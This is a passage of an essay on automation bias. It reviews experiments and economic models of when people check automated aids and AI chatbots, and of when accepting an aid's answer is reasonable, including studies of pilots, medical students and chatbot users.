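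The pairs may have done no better because each person left the monitoring to the other, as research on social loafing would suggest. But the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, so they may have had little attention left for monitoring. And even if the students did loaf, they may have been relying on each other rather than on the machine.

The comparison between a machine and a human teammate has other weaknesses. Participants in the soldier experiments were much less likely to cite a moral duty to rely on themselves when their adviser was a machine, which suggests that they did not see it quite as they would a person. If pilots made errors because they felt too little responsibility, holding them accountable for their performance should have reduced those errors, but it had no significant effect in Mosier's 1998 study.

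People usually loaf less when others can identify and judge their individual work. Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledge that this is generally possible when a person works with a computer, so they attribute loafing to the feeling of being unnecessary, which they expect to be strongest when the machine seems more reliable than the person. Loafing would then depend on trust, so lowering people's trust in the machine should increase their effort under either hypothesis. To tell the two hypotheses apart, researchers would have to keep the machine's apparent reliability the same and vary only whether the person's own answer affects the outcome.

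## Do heavy workload and complex systems make people check less?

If people follow machines to save effort, they should check less when checking takes more effort. Trust alone does not predict this, because moving a gauge somewhere less convenient makes it harder to check without making the computer more accurate.

Checking can be hard for several reasons. A pilot may have other tasks that need attention at the same moment. The check may take many steps, such as calling up one screen after another. Or the pilot may find a reading easily but struggle to work out what it means. Researchers use "workload" and "complexity" loosely for all of these, but the difference matters here because a pilot with too many tasks may be unable to check, while a pilot with one tedious check could do it but may prefer not to.

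### Two other jobs to do

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, believed they had the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss things. In a computer flight simulation, their 24 participants used a joystick to keep a target centered and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. An automated system monitored four gauges. When a pointer shifted away from the middle, the system usually lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it failed to detect the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

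Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The system always detected 14 of the 16 (87.5%) for some participants and nine (56.25%) for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants whose automation alternated were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, far more than those whose automation stayed at either level. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The participants who had had steady automation improved but still caught fewer faults than those whose automation had alternated.

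The journal version, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), included a second experiment in which people only had to watch the gauges. They detected the automation's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. In this simulation, therefore, complacency occurred only when people had competing tasks, as predicted.

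It is less clear that the participants with steady automation were too busy to check. Those with varying automation had the same two jobs, did them equally well and still caught most of the failures. So the others could apparently have watched the gauges more closely without doing worse at either job. That might have taken more effort, but the researchers didn't compare effort between the groups.

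A miser who weighs effort against results should also have watched more closely when the automation was worse. Participants had seven faults to catch every ten minutes at 56.25% reliability, and two at 87.5%. But the two groups with steady reliability did not differ significantly, which Parasuraman and colleagues found somewhat surprising. With so few people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers' own explanation draws on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and strengthen that view each time it behaves the same way. On this account, the participants stopped watching because they thought they already knew how the automation behaved.

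The researchers told all participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but also to supervise the automation and respond to any fault it missed. Participants who neglected the gauges were therefore partly following instructions, and may look more complacent than they would if they had been told that the gauges were as important as the other tasks. The instructions cannot explain why the varying group did better, because every group received the same ones.

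### Can one task be enough?

Results like these led many researchers to believe that people rely too much on automation only when they are doing several things at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, tested that belief against the published evidence. They identified 890 papers and kept 40, six of which concerned health care. To qualify, a study had to give participants a way to verify the automation and let them do the task without it. They then rated how complex verification was in each task. They found automation bias in single tasks too, typically when people were diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a display, and when verification was complex.

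This fits the idea that effort discourages checking, and it need not contradict the gauge experiments. Glancing at four gauges takes so little effort that people may skip it only when something else needs their attention. A diagnosis may require comparing many pieces of information, which is demanding even when people have nothing else to do.

But tasks that are complex to verify also tend to require more knowledge, and people may follow an aid on those tasks because they are unsure of themselves. A comparison across 40 studies cannot separate the two influences. Few of the studies reported whether people with the aid did significantly worse than people without it. Manzey's space-capsule experiment was a cleaner test because it varied the number of readings within one task. The extra readings reduced checking only slightly.

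### Three medicines or eight

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that varied how much participants had to check. The participants were 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree in Australia. Each worked through nine patient cases on a simulated prescribing system. Every case came with a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which would put the patient at serious risk. The system gave no alerts in some cases and correctly warned about the dangerous medicine in others. In the rest, it did not warn about the dangerous medicine but falsely warned about a safe one.

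Students could look up any medicine in a standard drug handbook built into the system. The researchers told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check and believe the handbook if it disagreed with an alert. Simple cases listed three medicines, while complex ones listed eight, along with more symptoms, allergies and test results that might make one of them unsafe. The table gives the share of students who made each error.

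| Error | Alerts | Simple cases | Complex cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | None | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | Correct | 7.5% | 9.2% |
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | Wrong | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| Withheld a safe medicine | None | 3.3% | 12.5% |
| Withheld a safe medicine | Wrong | 69.2% | 64.2% |

Wrong alerts greatly increased both omission and commission errors. They did not do more harm in complex cases than in simple ones, as they should have if people rely on an aid more when there is more to check. They raised the share of students who prescribed the dangerous medicine by 33 percentage points in simple cases and 27 in complex ones. In another set of simple cases, the system interrupted students with a dose calculation while they were reading about a drug. The interruptions made no significant difference either, perhaps because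 the half-finished prescriptions were still on the screen when the students returned.

Lyell and colleagues suspect the two kinds of case were too similar in difficulty, since students without alerts missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines in both. But the students found the complex cases, which contained extra material, more mentally demanding.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) measured checking directly, using the system's record of when each student opened the handbook and for how long. Students opened it at least once in 64.7% of the cases, and 11 of the 120 never opened it. Fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine when the system gave wrong alerts than when it gave none.

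More complex cases did not make students less likely to look up the medicine that mattered. They did spend a smaller share of their time reading the handbook, 19.5% compared with 33.6% in simple cases. The median complex case took 5 minutes 25 seconds and the median simple one 2 minutes 45 seconds, so the approximate reading times are

simple: 0.336 × 165 seconds ≈ 55 seconds, or 18 seconds for each of three medicines

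complex: 0.195 × 325 seconds ≈ 63 seconds, or 8 seconds for each of eight medicines.

These figures are rough because the percentages cover only cases where students opened the handbook, while the median times cover all cases. But students seem to have read for about a minute whether they had three medicines to check or eight, as we would expect if people limit the work they are willing to put into checking. Since they looked up the important medicine just as often, though, they may have saved time mainly on medicines that did not concern them, much as Manzey's students skipped inessential readings.

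Students often made errors even after opening the right page. When the alerts were wrong, 46% of students missed the dangerous medicine despite opening the page that would have shown the danger, compared with 35% when there were no alerts. Of those who opened the page contradicting a false alert, 45.9% still withheld the safe medicine. Students who made errors with wrong alerts also spent less of their time reading than those who made none. They may have skimmed to save effort, or they may have seen no sign of a problem in the first few lines.

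### Why did the students who missed errors have a lighter load?

In an analysis published in 2018, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera found that students who missed dangerous medicines (omission errors) had a significantly lower mental load than those who caught them. If overload had caused the omissions, the students who missed the medicines should have had the higher load. The students also had no time limit and no other job to do, so a shortage of capacity is a poor explanation for their omissions.

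Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera conclude that these students put fewer mental resources into the task, and say this is consistent with a cognitive miser view of automation bias. Their conclusion assumes that the low load came first. But missing the problem could itself cause the low load, because a student who suspects that two drugs interact has to look them up, compare them with the patient's history and decide what to do, whereas a student who suspects nothing moves on to the next medicine. Researchers could test this by measuring load on cases that contain no dangerous medicine. If the students who miss errors generally put in less effort, they should report a lower load on those cases too.

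Even if less effort did come first, the students may not have been trying to save effort, because someone whose attention has wandered also does less mental work. The finding is therefore better evidence against overload than for unwillingness.

Commission errors are harder to fit into the miser account, because students who made them had about the same mental load as students who did not. Accepting a false alert without looking anything up should save effort, just as overlooking a danger does. The load may have been similar because an alert interrupts everyone and makes them decide how to respond, which takes some thought even for those who obey. Many of the students who obeyed had also opened the handbook, so they had not saved the effort of looking things up.

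Another theory about low workload is that highly automated work gives people so little to do that their attention shrinks. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) found evidence against this when people had to take a task back from automation and do it by hand. With a higher degree of automation, people who reported more workload than others were less accurate after taking over, while those who felt more engaged in the task responded faster, so engagement is evidently different from workload. However, the study did not reproduce earlier findings about fatigue and trust, so these relationships may not be very stable. It also measured how well people worked after the automation had stopped, which is only indirect evidence of how closely they had been watching it.

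### Readings that are hard to interpret

Even a reading in plain view can take effort to use. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. Lyell and colleagues describe the easier displays as dials with the danger zones marked, and the harder ones as plain numbers that required participants to remember the critical values for four kinds of measurement. People did worse at monitoring the numbers. This agrees with the prediction, but they may have looked at the numbers just as often and misjudged them.

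Another experiment in the 1992 report supports the same conclusion. Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three tasks at a time and introduced small irregularities into its performance, such as a slow drift of the target. Afterwards, participants reported noticing 50% of the irregularities in the joystick task, 40% in gauge monitoring and only 25% in fuel management, a complex task with several tanks and pumps. Only six people supervised each automated task, and they had to recall the irregularities later, so the differences are only suggestive. The experiment also showed that automation can free attention for other work, which Skitka's flight experiment had not. People were better at the joystick task when the computer handled the gauges or the fuel, though the benefit shrank with practice. But the researchers had disabled the controls for the automated task, so people had less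 to do even if they supervised it carefully.

Difficulty also makes people more willing to use an aid's answer. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), participants sorted shapes into categories, sometimes with automated help. When the task was hard, they were more likely to seek help, and the help influenced them more. They could have been avoiding hard thinking, but they could also have been using good judgment. Suppose someone sorts easy shapes correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 65%, and has an aid that is right 80% of the time on both. They should ignore the aid on easy shapes and follow it on hard ones, even if they enjoy thinking.

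In practice, an aid may also be less accurate on hard problems. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) studied automated advice on steering a ship to avoid a collision. In one of its experiments, the researchers made the advice wrong more often on harder problems because they considered that realistic. A problem was harder when the ships would pass closer together if nobody changed course, because it was then less obvious which way to turn. If the shape-sorting aid were right only 60% of the time on hard shapes, the person in the example would do better without it. People who rely on an aid more as a task gets harder may therefore rely on it most when they should be most careful.

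### What mode is the aircraft in?

Modern autopilots are harder to interpret because they can switch between some modes without any action by the pilot. Small labels on the main flight display name the current modes. In a 2007 study, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked pilots' eyes to find out how closely the pilots monitored these labels.

*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) described the experiment soon after the team collected its data. Ten captains and ten first officers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for two US airlines each spent about an hour in a simulator flying from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Changes to the runway, route and altitude forced them to reprogram the flight computer or restore a mode it had left. Three times during the flight, the researchers artificially changed a mode label to see whether the pilot would notice.

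The pilots looked at basic flight information far more than at the indications of what the automation was doing. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, and often did not notice when the automation changed modes on its own. At other times they looked at a label but did not think through what it meant for the aircraft's behavior.

Pilots can read a mode label with a glance at the main flight display, so the number of steps can't explain why they neglected the labels. Working out what a label implies is harder. Sarter and her colleagues attributed the failures partly to automation that is hard to observe and partly to gaps in the pilots' understanding of complex modes. According to Mumaw, pilots' training concentrated on how to operate the automation and covered too little about why a mode existed or when to use it. Pilots were supposed to learn the rest on the job,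 where they got little feedback and often had no one to teach them.

These gaps reduce the need for an explanation based on effort. Pilots who do not know that a mode is about to change have no reason to look for the change, however hard they are willing to work. But a cognitive miser might also neglect the mode labels, because they take more thought to use than a number such as airspeed. Better training wouldn't easily show which explanation is right, because it would both tell pilots when to look and make the labels easier to understand.

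The experiment was not designed to test whether complex automation reduces checking, since all the pilots used the same automation. Pilots also have good reason to look at airspeed more often than at a label that may stay the same for many minutes. And each pilot lacked a normal colleague to help watch the displays, because an experimenter filled in for the second pilot.

Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that people can know about something they have not looked at. A pilot who sees the altitude stop changing may correctly infer, without reading the label that confirms it, that the autopilot has leveled off. Some of the glances that pilots omitted may therefore have been unnecessary.

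## When is it reasonable not to check?

If some of the glances that pilots skipped in the eye-tracking study were unnecessary, skipping them was not a mistake. The term "automation bias" implies that someone has fallen short of a standard, but most of the experiments count errors without establishing how much an operator should check. The standard can't be to check everything, because checking takes time and attention that have other uses, and Skitka's students did better overall with an imperfect aid than without one. Even people who skip a check to save effort, as a cognitive miser would, may be right to skip it.

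### Accept the answer or work it out

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe the choice with a simple model. A person sees an AI's answer and either accepts it or solves the problem alone. A correct final answer earns a reward γ, and a wrong one costs a penalty β. Solving the problem also takes effort worth λ, whether or not the answer turns out to be right. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, the expected payoffs are

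accepting: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

solving: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ.

Accepting is at least as good as solving when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

The last term is the cost of the effort divided by the amount at stake. Suppose the person is right 85% of the time and the AI 80%. A correct answer earns $1 and a wrong one loses $1, so $2 is at stake, and solving takes effort worth $0.20. The last term is then 0.20 / 2 = 0.10, so the AI's answer is worth accepting if the AI is right at least 75% of the time. Accepting yields $0.80 − $0.20 = $0.60 on average, and solving yields $0.85 − $0.15 − $0.20 = $0.50, so the person should accept the AI's answer even though the AI is less accurate.

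Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance and blame the incentives rather than the person, who knows both probabilities and chooses rationally. But the choice isn't a mistake by the person's own payoffs, as resource rationality would suggest. It is misuse only for someone who cares about accuracy and doesn't have to make the effort, such as an employer.

The model also leaves out checking the aid's answer against other evidence, as opposed to solving the problem from scratch. For example, a pilot can compare a fire warning with the gauges, which may take much less effort than diagnosing the engine unaided.

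### Paying people to think for themselves

A bonus for solving a problem correctly by oneself can make up for the effort. In the model, the incentive to accept a less accurate AI disappears when the bonus equals λ / P_H, or about 24 cents in the example.

Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and confidence rating, and could either accept the answer or go to another screen to choose a category themselves. The researchers picked ten photographs that people tend to judge better than the AI, ten that the AI tends to judge better, and ten on which both do about equally well.

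One group of 60 earned 6 pence for every correct answer, however they reached it. A second group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus another 3 pence if they had chosen to solve the problem themselves. The researchers set this bonus so that solving every problem would pay the same as accepting every AI answer. Someone who solved everything would have time for about 15 photographs, while someone who accepted everything would finish all 30. Both would get half right and earn 45 pence (7.5 × 6 and 15 × 3). The third group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a 6-pence bonus that applied only to the 15 photographs on which the AI's confidence was low. The maximum payment was £1.80 under all three schemes.

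| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer. Differences in trust can't easily explain this, because all three groups saw the same AI with the same confidence ratings. The result is good evidence that people weigh rewards against time and effort when they decide whether to rely on a machine. It is weaker evidence that they dislike thinking, because solving one photograph left less time for the others, and people without a bonus may have accepted answers to finish.

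The bonuses also changed people's thinking less than the acceptance rates suggest. Many participants chose to solve a problem and then entered the answer the AI had just given them. Some of these matches must be honest agreement, but several participants said they did it for the money. On photographs that the AI judges more accurately than people do, offering the bonus on every photograph cut acceptance from 73.4% to 29.7%, yet accuracy rose slightly, from 81.4% to 84.1%. Accuracy would probably have fallen if people had stopped using the AI's answers.

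Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improved performance, but the overall gain in accuracy was one percentage point, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. They report this gain as statistically significant after giving more weight to participants whose results were more precise. A difference that small between groups of 60 would normally be indistinguishable from chance. People with the targeted bonus also found the work more demanding and completed fewer photographs. They gave about 15 correct answers each (accuracy multiplied by photographs completed), compared with 16 for people without a bonus and 17 for those with a bonus on every photograph. Whether the targeted bonus helped depends on whether an employer wants a higher share of correct answers or more of them.

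### When is a check worth making?

A simple rule can illustrate when to check an aid's output instead of accepting it. Check when

(1 − r) × d × L > c,

where r is the aid's reliability, d is the chance that a check catches an error, L is the loss from an uncaught error and c is the cost of checking. The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average.

Skitka's flight experiment suggests r = 0.88 for the aid and d = 0.97 for a person watching the gauges. With these values, a check prevents on average 0.12 × 0.97 = 0.116, or 11.6%, of the loss from an error. If an error costs $1,000, a check is worth up to $116. If the aid is right 99% of the time, a check is worth up to $9.70.

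A more accurate aid therefore makes checking less worthwhile, which can mean that more errors get through. Suppose a check costs $20. With the 88% aid, the operator should check every time, and errors will get through in 0.12 × 0.03 = 0.36% of cases. With the 99% aid, the operator should stop checking, and errors will get through in 1% of cases. The change still makes sense, even though nearly three times as many errors get through, because the average cost per case, including errors, falls from $23.60 to $10.

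This example treats a check as all or nothing. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who reviews an AI's draft and decides how long to spend on it. In one example, a mistake takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, and a missed one costs ten hours of work later. Reviewing then pays only if more than 5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85% of drafts contain a mistake. Above that threshold, the best reviewing time in minutes is

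5 × ln(share of drafts with a mistake / 0.0085).

This comes to about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain a mistake and 4 minutes if 2% do. In both cases, 0.85% of the finished drafts still contain a mistake. Until the AI is good enough for the worker to stop checking, improving it saves time but does not reduce the number of mistakes that get through.

Both calculations assume that people spot rare errors as reliably as common ones. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on using AI where mistakes have serious consequences, notes that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets. If the chance of catching an error fell from 97% to 70%, checking the 99% aid would be worth only 0.7% of the loss. Operators therefore have less reason to check a very reliable machine, both because it makes fewer errors and because they are more likely to miss the ones it makes.

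There is some evidence that people respond to reliability in this way. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with a higher-quality AI put in less effort and judged job applications less accurately than recruiters with a lower-quality one. But in Parasuraman's gauge experiment, people with much less reliable automation did not monitor it noticeably better.

To apply the rule, operators also need to know how reliable the aid is, and they can find out only by checking it. Lijo points out that they need about 3/q checks in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below q. For an error rate of 1%, that is about 300 checks.

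In Lijo's model, trusting an AI too much is also worse than trusting it too little. If a worker believes that 1% of drafts contain a mistake when 10% do, the worker spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, but the extra mistakes turn this saving into an average net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft. A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only seven minutes on balance. Someone unsure of a machine's reliability therefore has good reason to check more than seems necessary.

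### How often should an operator look?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that researchers can call an operator complacent only if the operator checks the gauges less often than the best possible strategy requires. An operator who follows that strategy can still miss signals. Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds, and the operator's other work makes it best to look at that gauge once every 20 seconds. The operator will then miss about half of the faults. In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, Moray and Inagaki object to blaming operators for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

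The objection applies to Parasuraman's experiment, whose participants had two other tasks to do. The researchers counted how many faults participants detected but did not work out how often participants should have checked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* later calculated the best strategy for a flight simulation of this kind and compared it with earlier data. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with complacency. The best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, although under the simple rule people should check less as reliability rises. The standard for judging operators therefore depends on which losses a model includes.

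The aided students in Skitka's experiment could have monitored better. They could check the aid by glancing at gauges they knew to be accurate, and the unaided students caught nearly all the events that the aid missed, with no noticeable loss in their tracking performance. Some medical students in Lyell's prescribing experiment never opened the drug handbook, despite explicit instructions to double-check.

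This is a strong reply to the claim that operators who miss errors are already monitoring as well as they can, but a weaker reply to the claim that they are doing what is reasonable for them. Both experiments were simulations, and if the students lost nothing by making an error, L was zero for them and even a glance was not worth the effort. They may have been wrong to ignore their instructions, but that does not mean they misjudged how much checking was worth their while.

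In a 2012 paper discussed by Aerossurance, the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones recommends replacing "complacency" with two explanations: a person may fail to see a risk, or may see it and accept it. Her distinction helps explain a near miss on a railway near Doncaster, England, in May 2015. A team of track workers walked back from their worksite after lunch without having the trains stopped. They had done the same earlier without incident and assumed it would be safe again. All of them later agreed that complacency had played a part. But their own lives were at risk, and one uneventful walk is very little evidence about a rare danger, so they seem to have underestimated the risk rather than knowingly accepted it.

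### Who bears the loss?

Often the person who could check is not the one who suffers if an error gets through. Suppose a clerk uses an automated aid to process insurance claims. An error costs the customer $1,000, but the clerk gets only a reprimand, which the clerk would pay $50 to avoid. A check takes effort that the clerk values at $2, and it catches 97% of errors. If the aid is 88% reliable, a check is worth 12% × 97% × $50 = $5.82 to the clerk, so the clerk checks. If the aid is 99% reliable, a check is worth only 49 cents to the clerk, so the clerk stops checking, although a check is still worth $9.70 to the customer. Stopping is reasonable given what the clerk stands to lose, but it is bad for the customer.

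The gap should be small for pilots, who are on board the aircraft, and larger for doctors, whose patients bear most of the harm from a missed diagnosis. Holstein and colleagues are particularly concerned about medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where heavy caseloads make it hard to think independently and the rewards for doing so may not reflect its value. They accept that when little is at stake, workers may legitimately prefer to save effort in exchange for a modest loss of accuracy.

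People who bear the losses also care about the total number of errors. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that halves its error rate with better screening while AI helps applicants submit three times as many applications. Harmful approvals rise by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5), even though each review is more accurate.

An employer could encourage the clerk to check by paying a bonus for accuracy, but the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that this becomes much more expensive as machines improve. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes their result, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. A bonus for correct results rewards checking only in the few cases where the aid is wrong and the check catches the error. With the 88% aid, the bonus would have to be at least 2 / (0.12 × 0.97), or about $17 per correct claim, to make a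 $2 check worthwhile. With the 99% aid, it would have to be at least 2 / (0.01 × 0.97), or about $206, which is far more than the $9.70 that the check is worth to the customer. The employer would also have to pay that bonus on nearly every claim.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version. If workers earn a fixed amount for each correct result, the pay needed to keep them checking rises at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Under more complicated schemes that reward only accuracy, the necessary pay still grows without limit as p approaches zero. The proof assumes that workers care only about money and effort, and that employers can't fine them. Many doctors and pilots would check from a sense of professional duty, and a $206 fine for each uncaught error would motivate the clerk as much as the bonus while costing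 the employer nothing.

Employers may even prefer a less reliable machine. In a theoretical analysis titled *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) found that an organization that wants a person to make an effort is more likely to leave the decision to that person and to invest less in the AI's reliability. The clerk example shows why this could make sense. With the 88% aid, the clerk checks every claim, at an average cost per claim of $2 in effort and $3.60 in customers' losses, or $5.60 in total. With the 99% aid, the clerk checks nothing, and customers lose an average of $10 per claim. Checking every claim with the 99% aid would reduce the total to $2.30, but the clerk would spend $2 of effort to save only 49 cents of their own.

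## Do people take the same shortcut with AI chatbots?

The automated aids in the earlier experiments each did one job, such as reporting engine fires or warning about drugs. An AI chatbot will attempt almost any question and explain its answer in fluent prose. Its answers are also harder to check. A pilot can compare a fire warning with the gauges, but someone who asks a chatbot to solve a puzzle may have only their own reasoning to check the answer against. Checking can then take as much thought as solving the puzzle without help, so a cognitive miser should be especially tempted to accept the answer.

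### A chatbot that was wrong on purpose

In January 2026, Shaw and Nave's *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reported three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants worked on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Like the bat-and-ball problem, each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. Most participants had a chatbot on the same page, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could consult as much as they liked or ignore. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. It sounded confident and added a short explanation in both cases.

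The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. Those who had one consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Followed the chatbot after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

The chatbot also made people more confident, even though it was wrong about half of the time. People who had it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those who did not.

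Shaw and Nave call this behavior cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning.

### How much did the wrong answers change?

The figure of 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones that many people give unaided. Someone who already thinks the ball costs 10 cents and then reads "10 cents" from the chatbot has followed it without changing their mind. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure. Shaw and Nave assigned people to the groups at random, so the chatbot probably caused that fall.

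When the chatbot was wrong, people consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles and followed it in 79.8% of those cases, so they accepted its wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles (0.528 × 0.798). But their error rate was only 14.3 points higher than that of people without a chatbot. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, they would have avoided roughly a third of the errors they accepted from it (14.3 / 42) had they worked alone. On the same assumption, the effect was still large on the puzzles where they consulted it, raising their error rate by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528).

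People with the chatbot also did better overall. If it was right on half the puzzles, they answered about (71.0 + 31.5) / 2 = 51% correctly, compared with 46% for people without it. Participants had no obvious reason to suspect that someone had tampered with the chatbot. Under the accept-or-solve model, people who solve fewer than half of such puzzles should accept a chatbot's answers if they expect it to be right more often than they are. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

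The follow rate also can't separate people who never examined an answer from those who examined it and found it convincing. A participant could read the chatbot's explanation, try the sum and make the same mistake. Meyer and Frederick found that people often stick with the tempting answer even after reflection. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong answers nearly three times as often as right ones (20.2% versus 7.3%), so at least some of them were judging what they read.

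### A deadline, and a reward with feedback

If people follow a chatbot because they lack the capacity to think more, a deadline should make them rely on it more. In the second experiment, all 485 participants could use the chatbot on every puzzle but one, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The deadline made thinking harder, since accuracy on the puzzle without the chatbot was 32.6% with a deadline and 46.9% without one. But people with a deadline consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for the others, and they followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% versus 74.6%). Asking a chatbot also takes time, which may be why the deadline did not increase its use.

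Shaw and Nave's combined results give little support for their claim that the chatbot reduced the effect of time pressure when it was right. The deadline lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both when people had no chatbot and when the chatbot was right. When it was right, frequent users lost less accuracy to the deadline (from 80.0% to 71.3%) than people who rarely or never used it (from 51.5% to 34.0%). However, the frequent users had chosen to use it, and may have differed from the others in other ways.

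The third experiment tested whether people would think harder if they were paid to get the puzzles right. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other group, and accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2% versus 87.6%). The paid group was therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they had simply lost faith in the chatbot, they should have rejected more of its right answers as well.

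This is the best evidence in the three experiments for the miser hypothesis, because people evidently could catch more mistakes than they usually did. But the design combined the reward with feedback, so someone who was already trying hard could have learned from the feedback that the puzzles contained traps, and done better without extra effort. To tell whether the money mattered, researchers would have to offer it to some people without the feedback.

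The reward and feedback also helped people when they had no chatbot:

| | Correct without the chatbot | Correct when the chatbot was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 11.7 points |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 18.7 points |

People caught more of the chatbot's mistakes partly because they were solving more puzzles correctly anyway. Its wrong answers still lowered their accuracy below what they managed alone, by at least as much as before. The apparent growth in that drop, from 12 to 19 points, may be due to chance, since each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot.

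### Does cognitive surrender go beyond saving effort?

Shaw and Nave argue that cognitive surrender is "a reallocation of cognitive control rather than mere effort saving". In their theory, AI is a System 3, which works outside the brain alongside intuitive System 1 and deliberate System 2. They propose that people treat AI's fluent, confident answers as authoritative, so they scrutinize them less and feel less of the doubt that would normally start deliberate thinking. This explanation closely resembles the authority hypothesis that Mosier and Skitka proposed in 1996.

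Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive surrender from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a tool a defined part of a task, such as a long sum to a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning. To estimate how often each occurred, they looked at cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. In 73.2% of these cases, people followed the chatbot, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In 19.7%, people rejected its answer and gave the correct one, which they counted as offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected its answer but gave a wrong one of their own.

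These measures don't fit the definitions well. Someone who rejects the chatbot's answer and solves the puzzle alone has not offloaded the reasoning, and someone who accepts the answer after making a mistake in testing it has not given up control. The percentages show how often people caught an error, but not how they were thinking when they missed one.

Differences between people are consistent with their following chatbots both out of trust and to save effort. Shaw and Nave compared people's odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right with their odds when it was wrong. Trust in AI made the most difference, with the ratio between these odds 2.8 times as large for people one standard deviation higher in trust. The ratio was 17% smaller for people one standard deviation higher in need for cognition, and 31% smaller for those one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test.

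In the first experiment, people who enjoy thinking consulted the chatbot less, as the miser hypothesis predicts. But when they did consult it, they were not reliably less likely than others to follow its wrong answers. The link with trust is also uncertain, because participants filled in the questionnaires after the puzzles. Some may have reported more trust in the chatbot because they had just relied on it.

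Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, argue that cognitive surrender is nothing new. They see it as ordinary deference, like a patient's acceptance of a doctor's diagnosis, and expect that a confident human adviser giving the same answers would produce much the same results. They also find System 3 inconsistent, because surrender requires something external, so a person can't surrender to AI if it is part of their mind. They favor a rival theory, System 0, in which AI influences people before they start to think, for instance by choosing which search results they see.

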